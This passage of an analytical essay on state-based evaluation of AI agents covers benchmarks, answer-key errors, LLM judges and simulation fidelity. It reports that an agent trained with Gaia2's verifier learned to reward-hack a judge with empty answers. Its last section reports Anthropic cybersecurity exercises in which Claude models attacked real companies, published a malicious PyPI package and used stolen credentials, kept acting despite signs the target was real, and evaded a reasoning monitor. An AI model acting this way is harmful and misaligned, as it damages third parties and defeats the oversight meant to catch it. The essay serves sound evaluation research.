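that takes a request *r* and a state *S*, and returns a new state *S*′ and an output *O*. A copy of the service is good enough if it returns the same *S*′ and *O* as the original for every request that the tasks use. But *S* comes from the service's public specification, so the comparison leaves out everything else that the service does, and the formula cannot show that those effects are irrelevant.

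Pysklo and colleagues are still right to leave out such effects for many of Agent-Diff's tasks. A user who asks an agent to delete a misfiled document cares about the document, not the service's usage statistics. Leaving these effects out is also unlikely to distort comparisons between agents, because agents that make the same calls will set off the same internal processes.

Notifications are harder to dismiss. According to Google's *Events* reference page, a caller creating a calendar event can choose to notify all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. Google Calendar accounts for 60 of Agent-Diff's 224 tasks. If a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting and make sure that the guests hear about it, one run may notify them and another may not, with the same event in the calendar afterwards. The user asked for the notification in this case, so the record needs a field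 for it.

The hidden effects in World of Workflows differ from the ones Pysklo and colleagues dismiss. A user's clearance is business data that an agent could look up, and it would belong to *S* under their definition. A diff with a closed-world invariant would flag a change to that clearance if the copied system ran the workflows. But each company configures its own workflows, so a copy built from a service's public specification would not include them.

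Agent-Diff's narrower record therefore suits tests of whether an agent can use a standard service. A company that wants to let an agent assign equipment or close incidents in its own system needs the wider record, because the company's rules determine what those actions do. Premise 3 can hold for the standard service and fail for the company's system, even if the agent makes the same calls in both.

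A wider record also makes a closed-world check harder to write. In World of Workflows, updating a single incident produced 88 audit entries across four tables. Starting from the constraints is more manageable. Checking the rule about equipment, for example, requires each user's clearance, each asset's required clearance and a log of assignments, however many other entries the same action produces.

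### Which kinds of work the benchmarks cover

Li and colleagues list seven benchmarks, including their own, that run on databases an evaluator can control:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA-bench | communication | 2,413 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | business operations | 1,150 |
| AppWorld | everyday phone apps | 750 |
| WorkBench | office work | 690 |
| Agent-Diff | messages, files, projects, calendars | 224 |
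| τ-bench | retail and airline customer service | 165 |
| ClawsBench | email, messages, calendars, documents, files | 44 |

Of these 5,436 tasks, 44% come from ASTRA-bench. World of Workflows adds IT support and equipment management. None of these benchmarks focuses on legal work, medical treatment, engineering design or managing people. Even within office work, ClawsBench leaves out Microsoft 365, Notion, Jira and GitHub.

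In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 agent benchmarks, many of which don't check state, with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in O\*NET, a US government database, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Together, the benchmarks have tasks in about 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families. Among the benchmarks that check state, WebArena has tasks in nine families, AppWorld in seven and WorkArena in six.

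The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention although much of their work takes place on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designers choosing convenient work, with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, it limits how much the existing benchmarks can support premise 3, because designers have mostly tried state records on work whose results fit into tables. In a negotiation between two companies, much of the result may be what each side now believes about the other's intentions, which a database of contracts would mostly omit.

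### The costs of recording more

An evaluator who wants to close these gaps has to keep a larger record, and the first difficulty is storage. ServiceNow's *Differences Between Audit and History Sets* (2024) explains that the company intends audit entries to be kept forever, and that searching the audit table directly becomes less efficient as it grows. So when someone wants to see the entries for a single record, the platform copies them into a smaller history table.

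Logging can also slow the system it records. ServiceNow warns that auditing busy tables can affect performance, does not allow its table of alerts to be audited as a whole, and advises customers to audit as few fields as possible. Writing the entry in the same transaction as the change makes the entry less likely to be lost, but presumably makes each change take longer. Logging could also create a loop if a new audit entry triggered a rule whose changes created more entries. The platform skips rules and workflows triggered by new audit entries, partly to prevent such loops, according to ServiceNow's *Viewing Sys Audit and Audit Relationship Change tables* (2026).

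If the agent reads the log as well, the company also pays for the extra text. In World of Workflows, audit entries raised the average cost per task from 14 to 41 cents for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Sonnet also succeeded more often, its cost per clean success fell from about $45 to $12. A verifier that queries the log after the run avoids this expense but runs too late to stop the agent from assigning asset E.

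Access is another obstacle. According to an earlier version of ServiceNow's guide *Exploring Auditing* (2025), administrators configure auditing, and a separate security role controls how long the entries are kept. An outside evaluator would need an administrator to turn on auditing for the relevant tables before the run, since no one can recover entries the system never wrote. Gupta and colleagues do not expect most agents in real companies to have access to such logs, so they also test whether models can predict the changes the logs would record.

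Wider logging also puts privacy at risk. Audit entries contain old values and the names of the people who changed them, so a customer's former address can remain in the log after the customer has moved. Logging every read would help an evaluator trace a disclosure, but it would also show what every employee had looked at. This hardly matters in a test environment with invented customers, where the evaluator can record everything. On a live system, the shop could exclude addresses from its audit log, but a verifier that relied on the log could then no longer detect whether an agent had changed one.

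## Turning a goal into a query, and when a judge is still needed

Even a record that contains every relevant fact is useful only if the evaluator can express what the user wanted as conditions on it. Premise 4 is that an evaluator can do this. Suppose a customer writes to the shop: "The lamp I sent my mother arrived broken. Please refund me, send her a new one and apologize to her." The lamp cost 30 dollars. An evaluator might turn the request into three conditions, each of which can go wrong in two ways:

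| Condition | Wrong work that passes | Valid work that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The refunds table has one new processed refund for the lamp's order | A refund of 3 dollars | Two refunds of 15 dollars |
| The orders table has one new order for the same product, with the mother's address | An order that charges her for the lamp | A newer model, which the customer accepted because the old one had sold out |
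| The emails table has one new message to the mother | A message that blames her for the damage | An apology on a card in the parcel |

Let *G* be the set of final states that would satisfy the customer and *Q* the set that the query accepts. Runs that end in *Q* ∖ *G* are false passes, and runs that end in *G* ∖ *Q* are false failures. Precision is the share of passing runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that pass. A better query can sometimes improve both. For example, the first condition would handle both cases in its row correctly if it required the refunds to total 30 dollars. But no condition on the sender, recipient and date of an email can establish whether the apology is kind.

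### Errors in answer keys

A wrong answer key can cause both false failures and false passes in the same task. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench task about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed a compensation certificate only after the agent had changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wanted neither. The agent should therefore have looked up the customer and issued nothing, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed and one that issued the certificate passed.

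In one retail task, the policy allowed customers to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, but the answer key listed an exchange of item 8069050545 for itself. Other tasks left out information the agent needed, such as which credit card to charge when the customer had several on file.

Such errors are common in this benchmark. A Princeton University leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults, close to the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes faults including wrong passenger details, expected values of the wrong data type, cancellations that the policy forbids, and requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

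Other kinds of benchmark have the same problem. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests reject correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete work because they check too little of the requested feature. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compares finished office documents with reference files. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered OSWorld's scripts too limited to capture every detail and unusual case, so they manually inspected each run they reused.

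### Web checks that undercount success

To measure both kinds of error, researchers need a verdict that doesn't depend on the query. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. The experts read the agents' actions and reasoning, looked at the screenshots, and decided whether each run had succeeded. When a second expert reviewed one agent's WebArena runs, the two reviewers agreed on 89.3% of them.

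Measured against these verdicts, the benchmarks' own checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they marked about 44% of the successful runs as failures. In one WebArena task, the user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named the right park in a full sentence would fail, because the check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

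None of the 12 LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. At these rates, for every 100 runs that really succeeded, the benchmarks' checks would pass about 67 runs, 11 of them wrongly. The judge would pass about 119, 36 of them wrongly. The results for WebArena show the same pattern:

| Agent | Success according to experts | According to WebArena's checks | According to the GPT-4o judge |
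|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The checks undercounted Claude's successes by 24 percentage points and Qwen's by only 4, which put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. The judge also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts had GPT-4o ahead by 9 points.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that its own judge, WebJudge, running on GPT-4o, produced success rates for these runs that differed from the human success rates by 5.9% on average, compared with 9.8% for the benchmarks' checks. But an accurate overall rate is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because false passes and false failures cancel out.

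The recall of 55.9% is good evidence that hand-written rules reject valid work, but it also doesn't show how often a database query would do so. The WebArena and VisualWebArena checks in the study include matching the text of answers, comparing web addresses and inspecting page content. In the national park example, text matching failed, and no database was involved.

### What corrected releases have changed

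Benchmark designers have responded by repairing or removing faulty tasks. Cuadron and colleagues released τ-Bench Verified, which corrects the airline and retail answer keys and clarifies the policies. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks, drawing largely on Amazon's audit of τ²-Bench and on corrections that outside users submitted, several of them from Anthropic. These fixes came out with τ³-Bench on March 18, 2026, according to Barres, a co-author of τ²-Bench. The Princeton leaderboard instead offers a version with only the 26 airline tasks without known faults. That is quicker than repairing the other 24, but each remaining task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of an agent's score.

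Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Most of the agents shown scored higher on the new version, with the largest gain, 12.1%, going to Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The old tasks had evidently been failing agents that could do the work, as in WorkBench, where corrections raised GPT-4's score.

These corrections may give a one-sided picture, because developers have much more reason to investigate when a strong agent fails a task that looks easy than when it passes. False passes could therefore remain in a benchmark long after its false failures are gone. Checking every answer key regardless of the scores would be more systematic. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) does something close to this for tests in which a model turns a plain question into a database query. An AI agent examined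 the reference answers and wrote a report on each example, and database experts reviewed the problems it reported.

The faults described so far show that evaluators often write the wrong query, which makes any score from an unaudited benchmark suspect. But a careful author could correct most of these faults, so they don't rule out a correct query.

### Goals that no field captures

In one task that Lù and colleagues discuss, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the LLM judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A query for a new order would have caught this error. A query can also cover the cartoon character, even though a product table is unlikely to have a field for it, because the task's author can look at the boxes beforehand and write the right product number into the query.

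A goal can be turned into a query whenever the agent has to choose among things that already exist. This fails when the agent has to create something, because the task's author can't inspect an email that nobody has written yet. The emails table will contain the full text of an apology to a customer's mother, but a query can't determine whether it is tactful. Similarly, a program can confirm that a project plan stays within budget and never needs the same person for two tasks on the same day, but the plan can still be bad.

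For these goals premise 4 is false, and the evaluator needs a person or a model to judge part of the result. A program can still check the rest exactly. In the lamp example, it can check the refund, the replacement order and the recipient of the email, so the judge only has to assess the wording.

### Gaia2: exact checks with a judge for free text

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps. For each scenario, an annotator lists the smallest set of write actions that would complete it and records which actions depend on others. Only actions that change something count, so agents can look up as much as they like.

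If the lamp request were a Gaia2 scenario, the reference would be one refund, one order and one email. The verifier would then work as follows:

1. It counts the agent's write actions by tool. A run with two emails fails immediately.
2. It goes through the reference actions in order of their dependencies, and for each one looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and that it hasn't already matched.
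3. It compares fields that have to be exact, such as an order number or an email address.
4. For free text, an LLM judge receives the user's request, the reference text and the agent's text, and decides whether the two texts are equivalent under guidelines for that tool.
5. It confirms that the agent had already completed any actions on which this one depends. If the scenario specifies a delay, the agent must act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.

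The run passes if every reference action has a match. The judge therefore has to decide whether the apology is equivalent to one a person wrote, which is a narrower question than whether it is tactful.

Checking each write also detects mistakes that the agent later corrects. Gaia2's verifier would fail the earlier run in which the shop's agent cancelled order 1043 and then reopened it, because that run has two extra writes. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety. However, the verifier never treats two different write actions as equivalent. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails even if the user wouldn't care. Annotators therefore have to write requests that leave little room for choice, and real customers rarely write requests that way.

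Froger and colleagues tested the verifier in two ways. They altered reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and checked that the verifier responded correctly. They also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the results with those of an LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
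|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge inside the verifier, agreement was 0.96 and recall 0.89. This is strong evidence that exact checks should handle whatever they can. But the labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to return, so if a reference solution was too narrow, the verifier would presumably be scored as correct for failing an acceptable run. The test shows that the verifier applies its reference solutions accurately, but not whether they cover everything a user would accept.

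The judge was also a weak point in training. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent, the agent learned to send answers that contained no useful information but that the judge wrongly passed. This happened in search scenarios, where the only write action is the message to the user, so an exact check had no refund or order to examine. The researchers added a second judgment, the same for every task, about the style of the message. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

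### Agent World Model: a judge that receives the database changes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge the final decision but base it on the state diff. Their system, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks for training agents. Each environment is a working program with its own SQLite database. The verdict on a run takes four steps:

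1. When GPT-5 generates a task, it also writes code to verify it.
2. After the run, this code compares the database before and after, extracts the changes relevant to the task, and adds criteria for interpreting them.
3. An LLM judge, also GPT-5, reads this evidence together with the agent's transcript.
4. The judge returns "completed", "partially completed", "agent error" or "environment error". The first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0.1, while both kinds of error earn 0.

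Wang and colleagues chose a judge partly because generated software is unreliable. In a sample of 100 environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%, although many affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. If the tool for ordering the new lamp crashed, a query would find no order and the agent would be marked as failing, whereas a judge could see the crash in the transcript. This is a good reason to use a judge in a faulty environment, but it has little to do with whether success can be written as a query. Fixing the software would prevent the crash, but a judge would still be needed to assess the tone of the apology.

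To test the design, Wang and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of reward and compared their later success on τ²-bench:

| Size of the trained model | Judge reads only the transcript | Code only | Judge with database changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

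The combination also did best or tied for best on two other benchmarks. The paper describes the transcript-only judge as the weakest method, but agents trained with it did better than those trained with code alone at two of the three sizes in this table. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because code alone gave no credit for partial completion. It is also indirect, because a reward can train a better agent even if some of its verdicts are wrong.

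A separate test measured the judge's consistency, but not its accuracy. Three models each judged 100 runs five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times for 90.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 82.0% and Qwen3.5 for 76.3%. In training, an inconsistent judge could reward an agent once and then not reward it again for the same work.

### AJ-Bench: judges that query the environment

A judge can also look for evidence itself. In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues tested this with 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs that involved web search, files, Postgres databases and office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state. The judge then received the task, the recorded run and a set of tools, decided what to inspect, and returned a verdict. Shi and colleagues compared the verdicts with labels that people had assigned or checked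 for most of the tasks, using the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Access to tools raised the average F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But in a smaller test with other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it had tools. A stronger model could also make up for the lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without any.

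The gains were largest for presentations and smallest for Postgres, where GPT-5-mini's score rose by 0.02 to 0.67 and DeepSeek's by 0.06 to 0.73. The reported error rates imply that 47 of the 100 Postgres runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would still have scored 0.64. Even with access to the database, DeepSeek passed 57% of the failed runs and GPT-5-mini passed 35%.

DeepSeek's errors on Postgres rarely came from a lack of evidence. Only about 9% came from calling the wrong tool or none. In about 48% it misread what a tool returned, and in about 42% it had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For database tasks like these, which already had human-written verification scripts, replacing the scripts with a judge would introduce many errors. A judge of this kind is more useful where nobody has managed to write a script.

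One error that Shi and colleagues describe may not be the judge's fault. The task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. The agent left one copy of each file in place and moved the others. The judge examined the files, considered whether "all" included the last copy, and passed the run because it found the agent's reading defensible. The verification script required every copy to be moved, so the verdict counted as wrong. Many users clearing out duplicates would prefer to keep one copy where it was. The judge could not tell which result this user wanted by inspecting the folder, but the task's author could have settled this by adding "including the originals" to the request.

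## Whether simulated state behaves like the real system

Premise 5 is that simulated state behaves like the real system, so that an agent's success in one predicts its success in the other. Researchers call the closeness of this match fidelity. It covers the tools' replies as well as the changes they make, because an agent chooses its next step partly from the last reply. Even when the task and query are worded precisely, the verdict applies only to the database that the query searches. A simulated shop's record of order 1042 cannot be wrong, because the order exists nowhere else, but a real shop's database may list the order as cancelled while the parcel is already on its way to the customer.

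### From live services to invented replies

Pysklo and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and reproducibility. Some benchmarks, such as MCP-Bench, connect agents to live services. The replies are then real, but the right answer can change from one day to the next. Simple imitations of a service, known as mocks, always reply in the same way but leave out much of what business software does. A newer method, which researchers at PayPal have tried, has a language model make up the replies. In rough order of fidelity, the options are:

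| Environment | What answers the agent's calls | Example | Where it can differ from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | the service itself | MCP-Bench | nowhere, but its contents change between runs |
| Containerized copy | the original software or a rewritten version, running in isolation | Agent-Diff | in functions that nobody copied |
| Hand-written mock | simple functions written for the test | API-Bank | in many rules, limits and errors |
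| State kept by a language model | a model that writes plausible replies | PayPal's method | in any reply |

How closely a simulated environment behaves like the real system depends more on the software inside the container than on the container itself. Terminal-Bench's containers hold a working Linux system, whereas Agent-Diff's hold rewritten versions of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, whose original code is not public. World of Workflows uses the ServiceNow platform itself, so its hidden workflows are real software even though the company's data are invented.

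### Copies that match on the requests tested

Pysklo and colleagues argue that a copy need only return the same new state and reply as the real service for *R*\*, the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. If *f* is the real service and *f̂* the copy, the requirement is

*f*(*r*, *S*) = *f̂*(*r*, *S*) for every request *r* in *R*\* and every state *S*

The job is manageable because the requirement covers only these requests. The four copies support 108 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request), 37 of them for Google Calendar.

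The researchers check the copies with conformance testing. They send the same request to the real service and to its copy, and a program compares the structure of the two replies: field names and types, how long results are split into pages, and error codes. A language model also sends the real services faulty requests, such as ones with missing fields or extreme values, to find undocumented errors. The researchers then build those errors into the copies.

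Reproducing the real system's details can change an evaluation's result. When a program requests a file's contents, Box redirects it to another address, and the simulated copy does the same. In one run, Kimi K2 did not follow the redirect and received an empty file every time. After 15 steps it gave up and renamed a folder using placeholder data. A simpler mock would probably have returned the file directly, and the agent's mistake would have gone unnoticed until it used the real Box.

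But the tests check less than the equation requires. They compare the form of the replies but not the values in them or the state left behind, because two services will give the same new message different identifiers and times. A copy could therefore post a message to the wrong channel and still return a reply in the right form. The equation also covers every state, while tests can try only a few. For example, if the shop's real payment service refuses to refund an order twice but the copy does not, a test that refunds one new order on each system would find no difference. But an agent that retried a refund after a timeout could pay the customer twice on the copy.

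The argument also depends on the tasks determining which requests matter, but in practice the agent determines this. In one Linear task, gpt-oss-120b had to create an issue with high priority, which Linear stores as the number 2. It sent the word "HIGH" and learned from the error message that the field takes a number. It then sent an introspection request, which retrieves a description of the service's fields. Pysklo and colleagues list introspection of the real Linear as a source for their schema, but the agent got an empty response, guessed 3 and scored zero. Pysklo and colleagues don't say whether the copy or the agent's query was at fault. If it was the copy, the agent failed because it made a sensible request that wasn't planned for in any task.

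Unplanned requests are fairly common. An LLM judge found that agents chose a wrong or nonexistent endpoint in 10.3% of 3,955 runs. In about half of the runs, agents had no documentation and had to find the endpoints by trial and error. The real services would have rejected some of these requests too, so 10.3% is not an error rate for the copies.

A copy can also become outdated. In July 2025, Box introduced an API for hubs, which collect files in one place. A copy of Box made before then would reject calls that now work on the real service.

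Pysklo and colleagues call it a "design hypothesis" that scores on the copies represent scores on the real services. They don't report running the same agents on the same tasks in both, which would test this directly. Their evidence supports premise 5 for routine calls to well-documented services but is weaker for agents that explore. A pass rate on the copies could be several percentage points higher or lower than the rate on the real services.

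### State kept by a language model

Faithful copies take a lot of work. According to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, which PayPal's researchers published in February 2026, AppWorld's creators wrote about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. PayPal's alternative, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, replaces the database with language models:

1. A scenario lists the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the initial account data, the expected final state and the expected behavior of the agent.
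2. One model plays the customer and another plays the tools. The second model bases each reply on the account data and the current state.
3. A state tracker, also a model, reads the whole run so far and writes out the state in structured form. It changes a field only if a tool's reply indicates that the change succeeded.
4. An LLM judge compares the final state and the run with the scenario.

If a customer with a balance of $450 adds $100, the tracker should record a balance of $550. It recomputes the state from the whole run each time instead of updating its previous version, so one mistake doesn't have to carry over into every later state.

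The paper reports over 90% agreement between human experts and the judges, which seems to be the average of three figures: 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had invented facts, 94.7% on whether the simulated customer had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. The last figure matters most because it concerns the verdict itself. The paper describes it as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, but 82.7% of 50 is not a whole number. If it is instead the rate of agreement across the 150 pairs of labels, all three agreed on fewer than 82.7% of the conversations. Some of the disagreement may also be between the two experts, so the figure doesn't directly give the judge's error rate.

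The tracker was right in 92% of 50 sampled states, according to the majority view of three people. If errors were independent, all five states would be correct in only about 66% of runs with five tool calls. The final state might be correct more often than this, because the tracker rereads the run. The paper gives no separate error rate for final states, which the judge uses.

Errors in the state also affect the simulated tools, whose replies depend on it. The tools invented facts in 1.33% of runs with the default tracker and in 3.61% with the weaker GPT-4o as tracker.

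To see how much the results depended on the choice of model, the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and then with Gemini in all the simulating and judging roles. The five agents ranked in the same order each time, but their success rates changed. When only the judge was changed, GPT-5's rate fell from 86% to 76% and a small Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%. A company could reasonably use this method to choose between two agents, but not to predict what share of its customers' requests the chosen agent would complete.

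All of these checks measure whether the simulation agrees with scenarios written by PayPal's staff, not whether the simulated tools behave like PayPal's live ones. A simulated refund tool could therefore follow its scenario perfectly and still accept refunds that the real tool would refuse. The method makes more sense for tools still under development, when there is no real system to copy.

### How well models predict state changes

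It is easier to test whether a language model can simulate software when the real software is available for comparison. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the current state of a program, a tool call and the tool's source code. Each model had to write the tool's reply and list the changes to the state. The researchers then ran the code and compared its results with the models' answers. The 400 test cases come from 167 small programs, such as a fund management system and a login service.

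When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23%, or 19% to 25% with extended reasoning. A larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes gives more detail:

| Changes caused by the call | Correct state | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
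| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The ranges cover the seven models, and both columns require an exact match. Some models wrote the right message in the wrong format, which partly explains the low scores for replies.

Some large changes are simple, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily as changes get larger. Blocking a property for ten days in a row creates ten entries that differ only in the date, and in one such case six models got every entry right. Calls that change several unrelated fields are much harder.

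On cases with five changes in the original set, GLM-5 wrote the right reply 90% of the time but the right state only 2% of the time. An agent working in an environment simulated this way would receive sensible confirmations while the state drifted from what the real software would have produced. A verifier that queried this state could then fail an agent that had done everything correctly.

Models also invented rules. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart, and three other models rejected ordinary latitudes as invalid. In another case, DeepSeek refused to complete a task, saying it was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. If such a model simulated the shop's refund tool, it might refuse a valid refund because many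 shops have a 30-day limit, and the agent would fail because of a rule this shop does not have.

Exact-match scoring makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. In one case Qwen3.5 identified all five changed fields, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so the prediction counted as wrong. No model could have known the exact time, and most verifiers would ignore that field. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes involve values like this. Counting all these failures as correct would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on such calls from 19% to about 42%, so most of the errors have other causes.

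Differences between the two tests may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the 92% accuracy of PayPal's tracker. PayPal's tracker reads a reply that already indicates what happened, while Liu and colleagues asked models to work out the effects from code. The people who judged the tracker's states may also have accepted small differences that an exact match would reject. Many of PayPal's tool calls only look something up, and a state that stays the same is easy to get right. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 sampled calls changed anything, so the 92% is weak evidence that a model can keep track of an account that changes often.

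### Household simulators

Physical work is harder to simulate faithfully because a home has no database to copy. Researchers instead describe the home with symbolic predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false. For example, on_top(cup, table) means that the cup is on the table. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities that Stanford University researchers introduced in 2021, uses predicates to define the start and goal of each activity. The simulator works out which predicates are true from the objects' positions, contacts and temperatures, and a verifier can then query them much as it would query the orders table.

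Predicates leave out many physical details. A cup in the middle of the table and a cup about to fall off the edge both satisfy on_top(cup, table). In a real kitchen, a robot also has to work out from camera images whether the predicate is true, and may get it wrong.

ALFWorld turns household tasks into text games. At each step, the agent reads a description of what it can see and a list of the actions the game permits. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that this list reveals the state. For example, when the agent is at cabinet 4, the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there.

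Chen and Chen wrote a script called Patrol to find out how little an agent has to observe. It ranks places by how often the object turned up in similar places in the training games, visits them in that order and checks each for it. When it finds the object, it carries out a fixed sequence such as take, clean and place. One version checks the description and another checks only the list. Both solved all 134 games in the test set, while the expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3%.

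The researchers then altered the games and compared the scripts with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning:

| Condition | Script that reads descriptions | Script that reads the list | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Empty descriptions | not tested | not tested | 74.6% |
| False "take" actions in the list | 100% | 18.7% | 83.6% |
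| Both of these | not tested | not tested | 23.9% |
| 30% of accepted object-handling actions silently fail | 33.6% | not tested | 87.3% |
| False hint about where the object is | not tested | not tested | 64.9% |

The trained agent solved three quarters of the games without any description of the room. It noticed few failed actions when they happened, and retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually recovered later, when its next planned action was missing from the list of available actions. A real robot that dropped a bowl would have no such list to help it recover.

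In each successful game, the bowl is in the cabinet, so the record and the verdict are both correct. But the game doesn't behave like a real home, because it supplies information that a home does not. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* covers only six small models, with one run per game, and their training included no false lists or failing actions. It therefore doesn't show that current models would do badly in a real kitchen, though a high score on ALFWorld is little evidence that they would succeed there.

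### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A test can also reach real systems that everyone involved believes are simulated. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was supposed to attack a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

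Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

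In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

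A record of the simulated network could not have shown any of this harm, because the 15 systems were not in its tables. Even a closed-world check would have found no unexpected change. The model ran out of time while preparing a second package, so a check for the hidden information would presumably have recorded an ordinary failure. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching the transcripts of 141,006 runs for signs of internet access. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

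In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, mainly because of Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw each tool result from its run in isolation, they judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

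Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on the upload, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned the original upload route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

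Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at risk. A log of outgoing connections would have been better evidence, since the addresses it records do not depend on the model's interpretation of them.

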